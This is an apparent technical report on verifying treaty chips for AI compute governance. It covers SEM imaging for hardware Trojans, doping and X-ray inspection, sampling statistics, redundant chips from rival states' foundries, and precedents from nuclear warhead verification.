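The transistors lie underneath all the wiring, so technicians can reach them from the back of the chip without stripping the metal layers one at a time. In images taken from this side, bright dots mark the contacts, small metal plugs that join the transistors to the wiring above, and grey areas mark the insulating trenches between transistors. Most kinds of cell have their own pattern of dots.

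The microscope's settings determine how long step 3 takes. Vashistha and colleagues timed scans of a chip 1.5 mm on a side. With tiles 100 µm wide, the scan used 225 tiles and took 52 minutes. With tiles 20 µm wide, it used 5,625 tiles and took almost 22 hours at the same speed per pixel. Each pixel was about 49 nm wide in the faster scan and 10 nm wide in the slower one, so the faster scan may blur the contacts of a small cell.

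### The Red Team study

The best public test of this procedure is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues. Moos had designed four chips during his doctorate and had them made on 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes, so the team had both the layouts and the chips. The team couldn't alter finished chips, so Moos altered the layouts instead, according to *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the university's announcement as reposted by Innovations Report. The Blue Team then compared the real chips with the altered layouts, without knowing what had changed or where.

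Moos, as the Red Team, made ten changes per chip at random positions. Four imitated added cells by showing a filler cell in the layout where the chip had a working one. The other six imitated replaced cells by showing a different type of cell in the layout from the one on the chip. The 40 changes were spread over about 3.4 million cells.

The Blue Team thinned each chip with a computer-controlled mill, etched the back with choline hydroxide, and took several thousand SEM images in all. The images were mirrored because they were taken from behind. Small stitching errors had also turned the chip's rectangle into a slight trapezoid, so the team couldn't fit the layout to it just by moving, rotating and scaling. They used a perspective correction, like the one a phone applies to a photo of a page taken at an angle.

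To find added cells, the program looked for contacts wherever the layout had a filler cell. To find replaced cells, it took the first cell of each type as a template and compared every other cell of that type with it. If the pictures were too similar for it to decide, it compared only the positions of the contacts.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
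| Area examined | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Microscope time | 34 h | 23 h | 53 h | 36 h |
| Computing time | 2 h | 3 h | 5 h | 4 h |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, or about one for every 6,600 cells. An inspector could check all 517 by eye in a few days. Most governments could also obtain the equipment. *Unlocking Hardware Security* (Walendy, e7p and Becker) says that taking the images requires a well-equipped laboratory but ordinary computers can analyse them. The images, layouts and code are public, so either state could practise on them.

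All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Puschner and colleagues blame image quality. At that size, a speck of dust or a hair can cover a whole row of cells, and the team had no clean room. Dust and debris also caused false alarms at 161 cells across the four chips. The team expected better microscopes and machine learning to find the three missed cells.

A verification chip on a 130 or 180 nm process would have larger cells than any of the four, which should make them easier to tell apart. But Moos chose his changes at random, while a hostile state would look for cells that resemble each other.

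### A second look at the same images

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* reanalyzed the published images in 2026 using a different way of comparing cells. The method builds a reference pattern for each type of cell by aligning 50 copies and keeping only the contacts that appear in most of them, so dust on one copy doesn't end up in the pattern. The similarity of two patterns is the share of their contacts that match. For example, two sizes of OR gate have 16 contacts in total, of which 12 match, so their similarity is 0.75.

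The program flags a cell only if another type fits it clearly better than the type named in the layout. This makes the program less sensitive to dust, because a stray bright spot worsens the fit of every type equally.

| Replaced cells | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False alarms | 30 | Over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

So the original images did contain enough information to find the three missed cells. The older method worked much better on the 65 nm images, which had many bright specks that the program mistook for contacts. Inspectors could run both methods. The analysis took under three hours on a laptop for the 90 nm chip and about a day for the 28 nm chip, plus two to four hours of human checking for each.

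The same work found a problem that better pictures may not solve. Three of the four cell libraries contain at least one pair of cell types that do different things but have the same contact pattern from the back, and the 28 nm library has five such pairs. A foundry could swap one type for the other and the pictures would still match the layout. Stripping the chip from the front would help in some cases, but certain pairs also have nearly the same first metal layer.

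The states can fix this before synthesis with little effect on the chip's area or delay. They can find the look-alike pairs from the drawings in the process kit and forbid the synthesis program to use either cell. When the researchers did this for a 28 nm processor design, excluding nine cell types, its area grew by 0.013% and its delay by 0.047%. The foundry still has the forbidden cells, but nothing in the design looks like them, so a swap would be visible. If the states draw a treaty library, they could require every cell to have a different contact pattern.

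Both methods take their reference pictures from the chip under inspection. If the state that made the chip altered every copy of a NAND cell in the same way, the copies would still match each other. The references should therefore come from cell drawings the inspecting state has already checked. C. Liu, Wang and colleagues have done this for a 55 nm library, according to the 2026 re-analysis.

### Altered doping

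Changing a chip's doping doesn't alter any of its drawn shapes. In 2013 G. T. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues described hardware Trojans made this way and assumed that visual inspection couldn't detect them. This seemed reasonable because doping replaces only a tiny fraction of the silicon atoms.

Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that a scanning electron microscope can detect differences in doping. They took a 180 nm test chip with an array of cells that differ only in doping and polished it from the front down to the contacts. The cells looked almost identical under an optical microscope, but in the electron microscope images some contacts were clearly brighter than others.

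The effect is called passive voltage contrast. At the right beam energy, the beam knocks more electrons out of the surface than it delivers, so the surface becomes positively charged. If a contact leads to a large conducting region, electrons flow in to replace them and the contact stays bright. If a junction between n-type and p-type silicon cuts the contact off from most of the chip, few electrons arrive. Positive charge then builds up, pulls escaping electrons back, and makes the contact look dark.

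A contact can sit on n-type or p-type silicon, inside an n-type or p-type well, which gives four combinations. The layout determines which combination each contact should have. Sugawara and colleagues could distinguish one of the four at 1,500 times magnification, and all four from one another at 6,000 times and above. Covering the same area at 6,000 times takes up to 16 times as many pictures as at 1,500 times.

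They estimated that an AES encryption core of about 15,000 gate equivalents would cover 0.41 mm² on that process and fit in 77 pictures at the lower magnification. CAST's SHA-256 core has about the same gate count, so the SHA-256 module should be similar in size. A full doping check would take around 1,200 pictures, fewer than the Red Team study needed. The check also requires its own sample chips, because technicians have to expose the contacts from the front.

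The 2014 experiment distinguished types of doping but not amounts. If a foundry used the right dopant at the wrong strength, a transistor might be too slow or wear out early, and the experiment does not show that the images would reveal this. For Trojans that only speed up wear, Vashistha and colleagues recommend ageing tests and measurements of the supply current. The method also needs testing on each foundry's process. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* predicts that uniformly good doping images of an entire chip would be costly and difficult to get. A module of under half a square millimetre on an old process is probably the easiest case.

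### Small analogue additions

How the foundry built a Trojan's charge-storing capacitor determines whether images of the cell layer show it. Vashistha and colleagues rate a capacitor made like a transistor as the largest of the marks that Trojans can leave on the transistor layer. A program that checks filler positions for unexpected shapes should find such a capacitor.

The evidence is thin. Vashistha and colleagues had only a smart-card chip and no layout, so they used slow, high-quality images as the reference and edited faster images to imitate Trojans. They have not shown that the method detects a capacitor in real silicon. A capacitor made only of metal plates leaves no mark on the transistor layer, so inspectors would have to find it in the wiring.

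The state making the chip could also hide a capacitor among the decoupling capacitors already in the layout. Inspectors should compare each of these, including its connections, with its drawing. A chip that runs at 10 MHz may need few or none.

### Changes in the wiring

The images in the Red Team study cover only the bottom of the chip, so every cell would still match if a foundry connected the right cells in the wrong way.

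The established way to check the wiring is to polish the chip from the front and photograph each metal layer before removing it. A program then traces the wires in the pictures and compares them with the layout. Training such a program usually requires someone to mark up part of every layer of every chip by hand. *SAMSEM* (2026) aims to avoid this by adapting SAM2, a general program for finding objects in pictures, to trace metal lines, using images from 14 chips. It lists several causes of error, including polishing mistakes and dust that hides a connection.

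Inspectors can tolerate some tracing errors, because the layout shows where every wire should go. A gap in a picture is suspicious only if the layout has a wire there, and inspectors can then check the same spot on a second chip. They need to image the vias between the metal layers as well as the wires. They should also measure wire widths, because Vashistha and colleagues count a thinned power or ground line as a possible Trojan. Their own method can't yet detect this thinning.

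Foundries sometimes change a layout to improve yield. Vashistha and colleagues mention rerouted wires, extra contacts, and moved or resized cells. They assume that the foundry would tell its customer about such changes. Between rival states, the state making the chip should declare them in the record it files before fabrication, and inspectors should treat any other difference from the layout as a failure.

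### X-ray imaging

X-rays can show a chip's wiring without stripping away its layers. The most precise method is ptychography, in which a narrow beam steps across the sample in overlapping spots and a detector records how the sample scatters the beam at each one. A program then computes the picture that would produce all of those patterns. Combining pictures from many angles gives a three-dimensional image. For a flat chip, researchers usually use a variant called laminography, tilting the sample and rotating it so that the beam never passes through it edge-on.

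Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2021) showed that laminography can recover which wires connect to which, and their microscope can zoom in on a chosen region. The method has reached a resolution of 18.9 nm on a chip from a 16 nm process. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) describes work at the Swiss Light Source in which researchers took 2,000 scans of another 16 nm chip, each with about 200 beam positions of 0.1 seconds. The exposures total about 11 hours, not counting the time to move the sample. Because the beam always arrives at a slant, some depth information is missing, and the boundaries between layers can be unclear.

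Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz (2025) report a resolution of 4 nm in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*. They say an advantage of X-ray ptychography over electron microscopes is that it can image intact chips without destroying them, although electron microscopes can still show finer detail. In *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*, Fattaruso says that data collection took 40 hours and that a brighter beam could in theory cut this to one.

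Such a scan covers a tiny volume. The team recorded about 14,000 resolution elements per second, and 40 hours at that rate covers a cube about 5 µm on a side. The SHA-256 module on a 180 nm process, at 0.41 mm² with perhaps 10 µm of wiring, would take well over a century at 4 nm resolution. But wires on that process are more than 200 nm wide, and at 100 nm resolution the same rate would cover the whole module in three or four days. This estimate is rough, and nobody seems to have tried such a scan on a verification chip.

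This method would be hard to use for routine inspection. It needs a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays, and it reveals almost nothing about doping. The 6.2 keV beam in the 2023 experiment couldn't get through a chip of normal thickness, so technicians would have to thin the chip first. The radiation would probably also damage the transistors, so a chip shouldn't go back into service afterwards.

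Laboratory machines are much weaker. According to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026), commercial X-ray scanners typically resolve 300 nm to 1 µm, and the semiconductor industry has no good way to image chips in-house at resolutions finer than 500 nm, quickly and without destroying them. An experimental machine with an earlier detector took about 240 hours to scan one small region. A commercial scanner could show the thick upper wires of a chip made with an old process, but it would miss the thin lower wires and the contacts.

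### A second die in the package

An approved chip could share its package with a second chip that intercepts its signals. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) lists packaging as one of the stages at which an attacker can insert a Trojan. Imaging the approved chip would not show the second chip, and dissolving the package to reach the approved chip may destroy evidence of the other.

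Research on Trojan detection has concentrated on the chip itself, so the argument that inspectors could find a second die in the package rests mostly on the die's size. Even a small die is likely to be more than 100 µm wide, hundreds of times the resolution of a commercial X-ray scanner. Silicon absorbs few X-rays at the energies these scanners use, but the die's metal bumps or bond wires should stand out. Scanning doesn't require taking the package apart, so inspectors could scan every package and compare each scan with one of a package they have opened. Wiring inside the package that connects to nothing in the declared design would also be suspicious.

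The states can make it easier to check for a hidden second chip by choosing a plain package with a single layer of metal leads, or by mounting the bare chip on the board, where inspectors can see there is only one. A thinned die glued directly beneath the approved one would be the hardest to detect. Before relying on a scanner, the states should test whether it can detect harmless dummy dies placed this way.

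### How many chips to open

If the state making the chips alters a mask, every chip made with that part of the mask has the change, so inspectors need to image only a few chips well. They should open at least two or three to tell a mask change from dust, because dust falls in different places on each chip, while a mask change appears in the same place on all of them. However, a mask usually holds many copies of a small chip, and the state could alter only one copy. If the mask holds 16, inspectors need a chip from every position, and the surest way to get them is to pick a whole wafer before the foundry cuts it up.

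The state making the chips could also use a second set of masks for some of them. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* points out that, in that case, opening a few chips doesn't clear the rest of the batch. To guard against this, inspectors have to draw their samples at random from all the chips, including those already in service.

Suppose a share p of the chips are altered and inspectors open n of them. The chance that they pick only clean chips is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To be 95% confident of catching at least one altered chip, they need this chance to be at most 0.05, so

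n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

If 1% of the chips are altered, inspectors must open 299 randomly chosen chips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip (2.996 / 0.01005 = 298.1, rounded up). If 10% are altered, 29 are enough. When the altered share p is small, 3/p is a good approximation of the number needed.

The formula assumes a large batch. With 100 chips, ten of them altered, opening 25 gives the same confidence.

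If 80 chips sampled from a batch of 1,000 show no Trojan, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 36 chips in the batch are altered. Vashistha and colleagues overstate this result when they claim 95% confidence that the other 920 are free of Trojans. If just one chip were altered, the inspectors would have had an 8% chance of picking it.

The arithmetic also fails if the state making the chips can predict which ones will be chosen. To prevent this, that state would first have to list the serial numbers of all the chips. The two states could then pick numbers from the list with a commit-and-reveal coin flip, like the one in Cankaya and colleagues' gateway. Inspectors should collect the chosen chips immediately, before anyone can swap them.

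### When inspectors miss some changes

Inspectors may also open an altered chip and fail to notice the change. If they notice it with probability d, each chip they open exposes the cheating with probability pd, and the chance of missing it altogether is (1 − pd)<sup>n</sup>. The number of chips needed for 95% confidence rises accordingly:

| Share of chips altered | d = 100% | d = 90% | d = 50% |
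|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 332 | 598 |
| 5% | 59 | 66 | 119 |
| 10% | 29 | 32 | 59 |
| 50% | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 100% (a mask change) | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The last column corresponds to the Red Team study's result at 28 nm, where it found three of six replaced cells. The formula assumes that each chip gives inspectors an independent chance to find the change. That is true if dust hid the change, since the next chip will have dust elsewhere. But if the altered cell looks the same as the right one, inspectors will miss it on every chip they open, so a larger sample doesn't help.

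A real Trojan would probably be easier to notice than a single replaced cell, because recognising a secret 64-bit pattern takes dozens of gates. If a Trojan altered only four cells and inspectors had a 50% chance of noticing each one, they would notice at least one 94% of the time, provided the misses were independent.

Imaging 299 chips at 34 hours each, the time the 90 nm chip took, would keep one microscope busy for about 14 months. The SHA-256 module has about a fifth of that chip's area, so it might take seven hours a chip, or 12 weeks for all 299. Vashistha and colleagues' approach suggests that inspectors could save time by imaging the first few chips slowly and checking them against the layout, then scanning the rest quickly and comparing them with the first few. At 52 minutes a scan, 299 chips would take 11 days, if such coarse images were good enough.

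The states would still have to decide how small a share of altered chips they need to be able to detect. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) recommends setting the level of assurance by how critical the chip is. A chip that monitors a treaty would need close to the highest level, which favours making a small batch so that inspectors can sample a large share of it.

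### Two foundries, two sets of references

Because the two states' chips contain different cells, each version needs its own doping test, list of look-alike pairs, and reference pattern for every type of cell. The settings used for one version may not work for the other. According to *SAMSEM*, SEM images vary widely with the microscope, its detectors and its settings.

The states also have to report error rates separately for each foundry. The 2026 method raised 16 false alarms on one chip and over 5,000 on another, and the older method did best on the chip where the newer one did worst. If the states reported one average, a state whose cells are hard to tell apart could use the other's good results to conceal its own poor ones. State B might also need to open twice as many of State A's chips as State A opens of State B's, so the agreement should fix the confidence that inspectors must reach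 and let the number of chips differ.

Measuring the error rates takes fairly little work, because the states can copy the Red Team's approach and avoid making altered chips. Someone the inspectors don't know edits a copy of the layout, and the inspectors compare it with images they already have. The trial has to be much larger than the Red Team's, though, because a method that detects only 74% of changes would still find ten out of ten about one time in 20. If a method finds all of 299 planted changes, the states can be 95% confident that it detects at least 99% of changes. The arithmetic is the same as for sampling chips, but each extra test requires only an edit to a file.

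The planted changes should include swaps between the most similar cells, since random changes make the method look more accurate than it is. The 2026 re-analysis took the pairs that are hardest to tell apart in the four libraries and compared every copy of each cell with the reference pattern of the other cell in the pair. At 65 nm, the program missed up to about a fifth of the swaps for eight of the ten most similar pairs, and about half for the other two. Inspectors need these miss rates for each pair at each foundry, and they have to measure them again whenever the foundry changes its cell library.

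## Running both states' chips side by side

Inspectors can open only a sample of chips, so an altered one may remain in service. Each device can instead contain a chip from each state, give both chips the same input, and release an answer only when their outputs match. An altered chip's first wrong answer then causes a mismatch, and neither state has to trust the other's foundry.

Engineers compare the outputs of redundant computers in aircraft, railways and spacecraft, usually to survive accidental faults. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya reviews attempts to use such comparisons against deliberate faults. In one, called SAFER PATH, a small trusted circuit spreads a program over banks of processors that may contain Trojans. The prototype used 30 identical cores on a single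 FPGA, so it didn't test whether processors from different makers would protect each other.

### What a common design adds

Two SHA-256 chips designed by separate teams will produce the same hash for every complete message, because the standard allows only one. The chips may still behave differently if the `load` pin drops halfway through a block or `read` goes high too early. Both designs could be reasonable, and a state that cheats could blame its mismatches on such differences.

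When both netlists match one reference design, the chips should show the same values at their pins on every tick, whatever the input. Any mismatch means that a chip is faulty, something disturbed it, or somebody altered it. The comparison can also cover the ticks between hashes, when the output pin should carry 0.

Both chips share every flaw in the reference design. Cankaya warns that devices that check each other should not share vulnerabilities or much of their code or architecture, and the two versions of a ported design share all their logic. This seems acceptable for the SHA-256 module, because the states can prove that the reference design meets the standard. A programmable processor leaves far more room for shared flaws, so two independent designs may be the better choice, even if they produce some innocent mismatches.

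### From the fibre to both chips and out again

Suppose the device sits in a data centre that State A runs, and State B wants assurance about the traffic leaving the centre. State A worries that State B's chip will leak State A's data, and State B worries that State A's chip will report false hashes.

**Splitting the input.** Both chips have to receive the real traffic. If State A supplied one receiver for both, it could feed them the same false data and their outputs would still match. The signal therefore has to be split in the optical fibre, before any electronics, and each state needs its own receiver. A simple splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light crosses from one to the other. It has no logic, and Cankaya expects both parties to be able to inspect it with a microscope. If they need to take it apart, they can swap in a spare and send the original to a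 laboratory.

If both chips share one clock, the device can compare their pins on every tick, sampling late enough for the slower chip to settle. Alternatively, each chip can have its own clock, and the device can compare finished hashes. If State A's chip runs at 50 MHz and State B's at 20 MHz, a block takes 11.5 microseconds on A's chip and 28.9 on B's, so the pair can accept only about 18 million bits per second. Each hash needs a sequence number so that the device compares the right two, and a deadline because a chip could otherwise signal by answering late. Separate clocks remove the shared clock wire, which somebody could tamper with, but the device then misses anything odd that a chip does between hashes.

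If a single device compared the two chips' outputs, both states would have to trust it. Aarne and Petrie would protect it with an enclosure, or perhaps several nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc. They do not cover the technical details of joining the two chips. In Cankaya's scheme, splitters copy the outputs to both sides so that each can compare them itself.

**Re-sending the result.** Even a correct hash can carry a hidden signal in the wavelength or timing of the light. State A has the secrets to protect, so it controls the last equipment before the exit. This equipment turns the light into electrical bits and sends them out again as new light, at fixed or random times. A splitter placed after this equipment returns a copy to State B's comparator inside the device, which checks that State A hasn't changed the hash. The device sends no timestamps, since their last digits could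 hide data, and each state keeps its own record of when a hash arrives.

State B's comparator now needs a way to raise an alarm, but it can only send signals out through State A's equipment. Cankaya lists the alarm channel as an open question. One possible answer is a hash chain. State B picks a secret value, hashes it 525,600 times and publishes the final result. Each minute for a year, its comparator releases the preceding value in the chain, but only if everything has matched. State A can check each value by hashing it once and comparing the result with the value released before it, so State B can't hide a message in the value. State A can't calculate the next value, so it can't fake the signal, and if the values stop, something is wrong. Because the comparator holds a secret, State B needs an enclosure or guards to stop State A from opening it.

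### What a deliberate fault can reveal

State B's chip handles State A's traffic, and it could contain a hidden circuit that gives a wrong hash whenever a secret bit is 1. The device would then withhold the hash, and State B would learn the bit from the gap. Cankaya, who credits Yen and Joye with describing this leak, proposes that the parties agree on a limit for faults and investigate if there are more.

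A fault conveys one bit if the chip can control only whether it fails at one fixed moment, but much more if it can also control when it fails. At 10 MHz, the SHA-256 module hashes about 1.5 billion blocks a day. A single fault during any one of those blocks could convey about 30 bits through its timing, so one fault a day for nine days could reveal a 256-bit key. Cankaya and colleagues count timing in this way for a related leak, in which a data centre operator hides messages in faked hardware failures. They assume 96 failures a day among 200,000 AI chips and up to 13 bits per failure, or about a kilobit a day.

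The states can shrink the leak by reporting less about each mismatch. If the device reveals only the hour of each mismatch, and the states remove a chip after its third, the timing of those three mismatches can convey at most about 37 bits over a year. Engineers can then open the removed chip and look for the circuit that caused them.

State A could also abuse faults. If traffic kept flowing after a mismatch, State A could make its own chip fail whenever it wanted to send traffic that no hash would record. The device should therefore stop the traffic until both states agree to restart it. A passive tap can't stop traffic, so if the states used one, State B would learn about the unrecorded traffic only after it had left.

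### One block through both chips

The standard's best-known test message is "abc". Its 24 bits, the padding and the length fill one block, which takes 577 ticks to load and hash. Each chip then sends out its 256-bit hash in 256 ticks. At 10 MHz the whole process takes 83 microseconds. Both chips should send this value, written here in hexadecimal:

```
ba7816bf 8f01cfea 414140de 5dae2223
b00361a3 96177a9c b410ff61 f20015ad
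```

If all 256 bits match, the device releases the hash.

Suppose a particle strike flips one register in State B's chip just before the read-out, changing the first word of its hash to `ba7816be`. The first 31 bits still match. On the 32nd tick, State A's chip sends a 1 and State B's sends a 0, and `locked` goes to 1 at the next clock edge. The device has to store the hash until all 256 bits have matched, because otherwise it would already have released 31 of them.

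The number of differing bits is a clue to the cause. An error early in the 64 rounds changes about half of the hash's bits, and the chance that the first ten still match is about one in 1,000. A single wrong bit suggests that the error occurred in the last few ticks.

To find out which chip was wrong, the states can hash the same block on an ordinary computer, but they must first agree on what the block was. State A might have given its own chip an innocent block while the real traffic contained something else. The two chips' hashes would then differ in about half of their bits, and State A could present the innocent block as proof that its chip was right. Each state should therefore keep its own recording of the latest blocks inside the device, sealed unless there is an investigation.

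Running the block again on the suspect chip narrows down the cause:

| Result of the re-run | Possible causes | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong every time | Broken wire, timing error, or a Trojan that reacts to the block's contents | Remove the chip and open it |
| Wrong only at some temperatures or voltages | Timing error or ageing, or a Trojan made to look like one | Measure the chip, then open it |
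| Correct every time | Particle strike, voltage glitch, or a Trojan that counts events | Charge the fault to the budget and watch for a repeat |

The states cannot tell from a mismatch alone whether it was an accident or an attack. Cankaya points out that a state could dismiss real cheating as a malfunction, while treating every bug as a treaty violation would soon destroy the agreement. The states therefore have to measure how often innocent mismatches happen before they rely on the device. If 30 pairs of chips run for ten days without a mismatch, the states can be 95% confident that innocent mismatches happen less than once in 100 days per pair, under the test conditions.

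### Whether rivals need a chip that both trust

Cankaya recommends that researchers strongly de-prioritise general-purpose processors and AI accelerators that two rival states could both trust. This recommendation doesn't cover the SHA-256 module, which is neither. But Cankaya's working paper also treats any chip that the relying state did not make as untrusted, even after inspection, and that would include State A's copy of the module.

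Time is probably the strongest reason for this position. Cankaya wants a system that states can add to existing data centres within weeks or months, using parts already on sale. Porting a design to two foundries, testing the chips and opening samples would take much longer. The comparison also favours the defender, because an attacker must get past every layer on every attempt to stay hidden.

The argument that Trojans are too hard to detect in silicon is weaker for a small chip on an old process. Cankaya cites Trojans made by altering the doping, which are said to be nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope, but the types of doping could be told apart in the 2014 experiment on a 180 nm chip. Cankaya also needs each state to have a processor that it trusts on its own, and concedes that security agencies take years to harden even the signal processors that turn light into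 bits. Porting a published design to each state's foundry is one way to supply such a processor, so the two approaches are more compatible than the dispute suggests.

Cankaya and colleagues do without a jointly trusted chip, partly because Ilhan and colleagues found that no single technique was sufficient. Ilhan and colleagues instead argue for several layers of checks. They also suggest neutral verification authorities and ways of sharing data that protect a foundry's secrets.

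Layered checks work only if they miss different Trojans. If three checks each miss a Trojan 20% of the time, independently, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. But a state that knows all three will look for a Trojan that every one of them misses, such as a swap between two cells that look alike from the back of the chip and behave differently only after a secret trigger. Electrical tests and imaging could both pass that chip. Running a second chip from another foundry alongside it would still expose the Trojan as soon as it changed an output. Redundancy is a strong extra layer because the same attack has to work at a foundry the attacker doesn't control.

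FlexHEG proposes putting a trusted processor beside each AI chip. Aarne and Petrie stress that such a processor can be used to make claims about what the AI chip has done and will do, and can also enforce rules. The processor stays with the AI chip if somebody moves the chip to a secret data centre, whereas a gateway covers only the sites that inspectors know about. That seems a good reason to keep working on trusted processors, even if gateways come first.

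To build trust, Petrie and colleagues would have experts from both sides review the design documents and source code, question every unexplained choice, and correct flaws in the next generation. Aarne and Petrie add that factory machines could need an international representative's permission before making any other design, and that someone other than the manufacturer would test every processor. These measures would also help a ported chip. But Aarne and Petrie admit that enclosures are much harder to verify than logic, and Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon make hardware fully tamper-proof against a state. Cankaya instead relies on cameras and guards around the building, which becomes expensive if the chips are spread over many sites.

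Using two chips reduces the need for inspection but doesn't eliminate it. Both states have to inspect the splitters, the enclosure and the wiring, because a bypass around the device would defeat the verification even if both chips were perfect. State A also has reason to open some of State B's chips, since comparing the chips' answers won't reveal a circuit that sends data out by radio or through the power supply. A state that has to rely on its rival's chip alone still needs all the checks in the earlier sections.

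Redundancy also can't keep a device running when one state wants it to stop, so the agreement has to make deliberate shutdowns costly.

### What happened with nuclear warheads

Arms inspectors have worked on a similar problem since the early 1990s. Measuring a warhead's radiation can show that the warhead is genuine, but the full data would reveal how it is built. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement and shows only pass or fail. The host has to know that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector has to know that it contains no hidden switch. Alexander Glaser of Princeton points out in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host who builds the machine and controls the room can make it show a green light at will.

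Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, review the attempts.

| System | Developer | Processor | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Brookhaven National Laboratory | Intel 186 and an FPGA | Custom |
| AMS/IB | US researchers | Intel 386 and 486, in five computers | ROM-DOS and Windows |
| TRIS | Sandia National Laboratories | 586 | ROM-DOS |
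| UK–Norway Initiative | Britain and Norway | 8-bit ATmega | Custom, open source |
| IBX | Princeton | 32-bit chip with an FPGA, 866 MHz | Linux |
| IBX II | Princeton | 8-bit MOS 6502, 1 MHz | Apple IIe ROM and custom code |

Most of the project teams praised simplicity, but few achieved it. Even Princeton's IBX, which had open software and few parts, ran on a processor and circuit board with proprietary designs. After about thirty years of work, no system had satisfied both host and inspector. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021), which describes the IBX, reports that developers had not settled on a common design approach.

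Kütt and Glaser used an Apple IIe computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have photographed the chip, recovered its complete circuit and built a replica from separate transistors. Two new cards connect the computer to a radiation detector. The program sorts 262,144 gamma rays into 12 energy bands and compares the counts with those of a trusted reference object, which takes two or three minutes. With small laboratory sources, the detector performed about as well as a modern one.

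The argument relies partly on the chip being small enough to understand completely and partly on its age, since nobody in the 1970s could have planted a backdoor for an inspection system that nobody had yet designed. Inspectors would still need to confirm that the chip in the socket is a real 6502 and check the newer parts on the cards separately.

A new verification chip on an old process would have only the first advantage. At about 14,700 gate equivalents, a SHA-256 core has around 59,000 transistors. That is 14 times as many as the 6502 but tiny by modern standards, so inspectors could plausibly account for all of it. But the foundry would make the chip after the treaty, knowing what it was for. The warhead record therefore supports using small chips and old processes, but it doesn't show that rivals will trust a new chip.

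Other warhead researchers have avoided having to trust digital electronics at all. *Passive high explosive neutron inspection (PHENIX)* uses an analogue information barrier. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (Philippe and d'Errico, 2020) describes a passive sensor whose material itself protects the data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* describes a method that hides a warhead's design without relying on electronics or software. The gateway's optical splitters play a similar role.

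Old processors might also help with the comparator. A 1 MHz 6502 is millions of times too slow to hash a link carrying 100 billion bits per second, but it can compare two 32-byte hashes in about 500 clock cycles. Including the time to read the hashes in, it could probably make 500 comparisons a second, so each hash would have to cover about 25 MB of traffic. This may be workable, since Cankaya and colleagues leave the amount of traffic per hash adjustable, but nobody seems to have built it.
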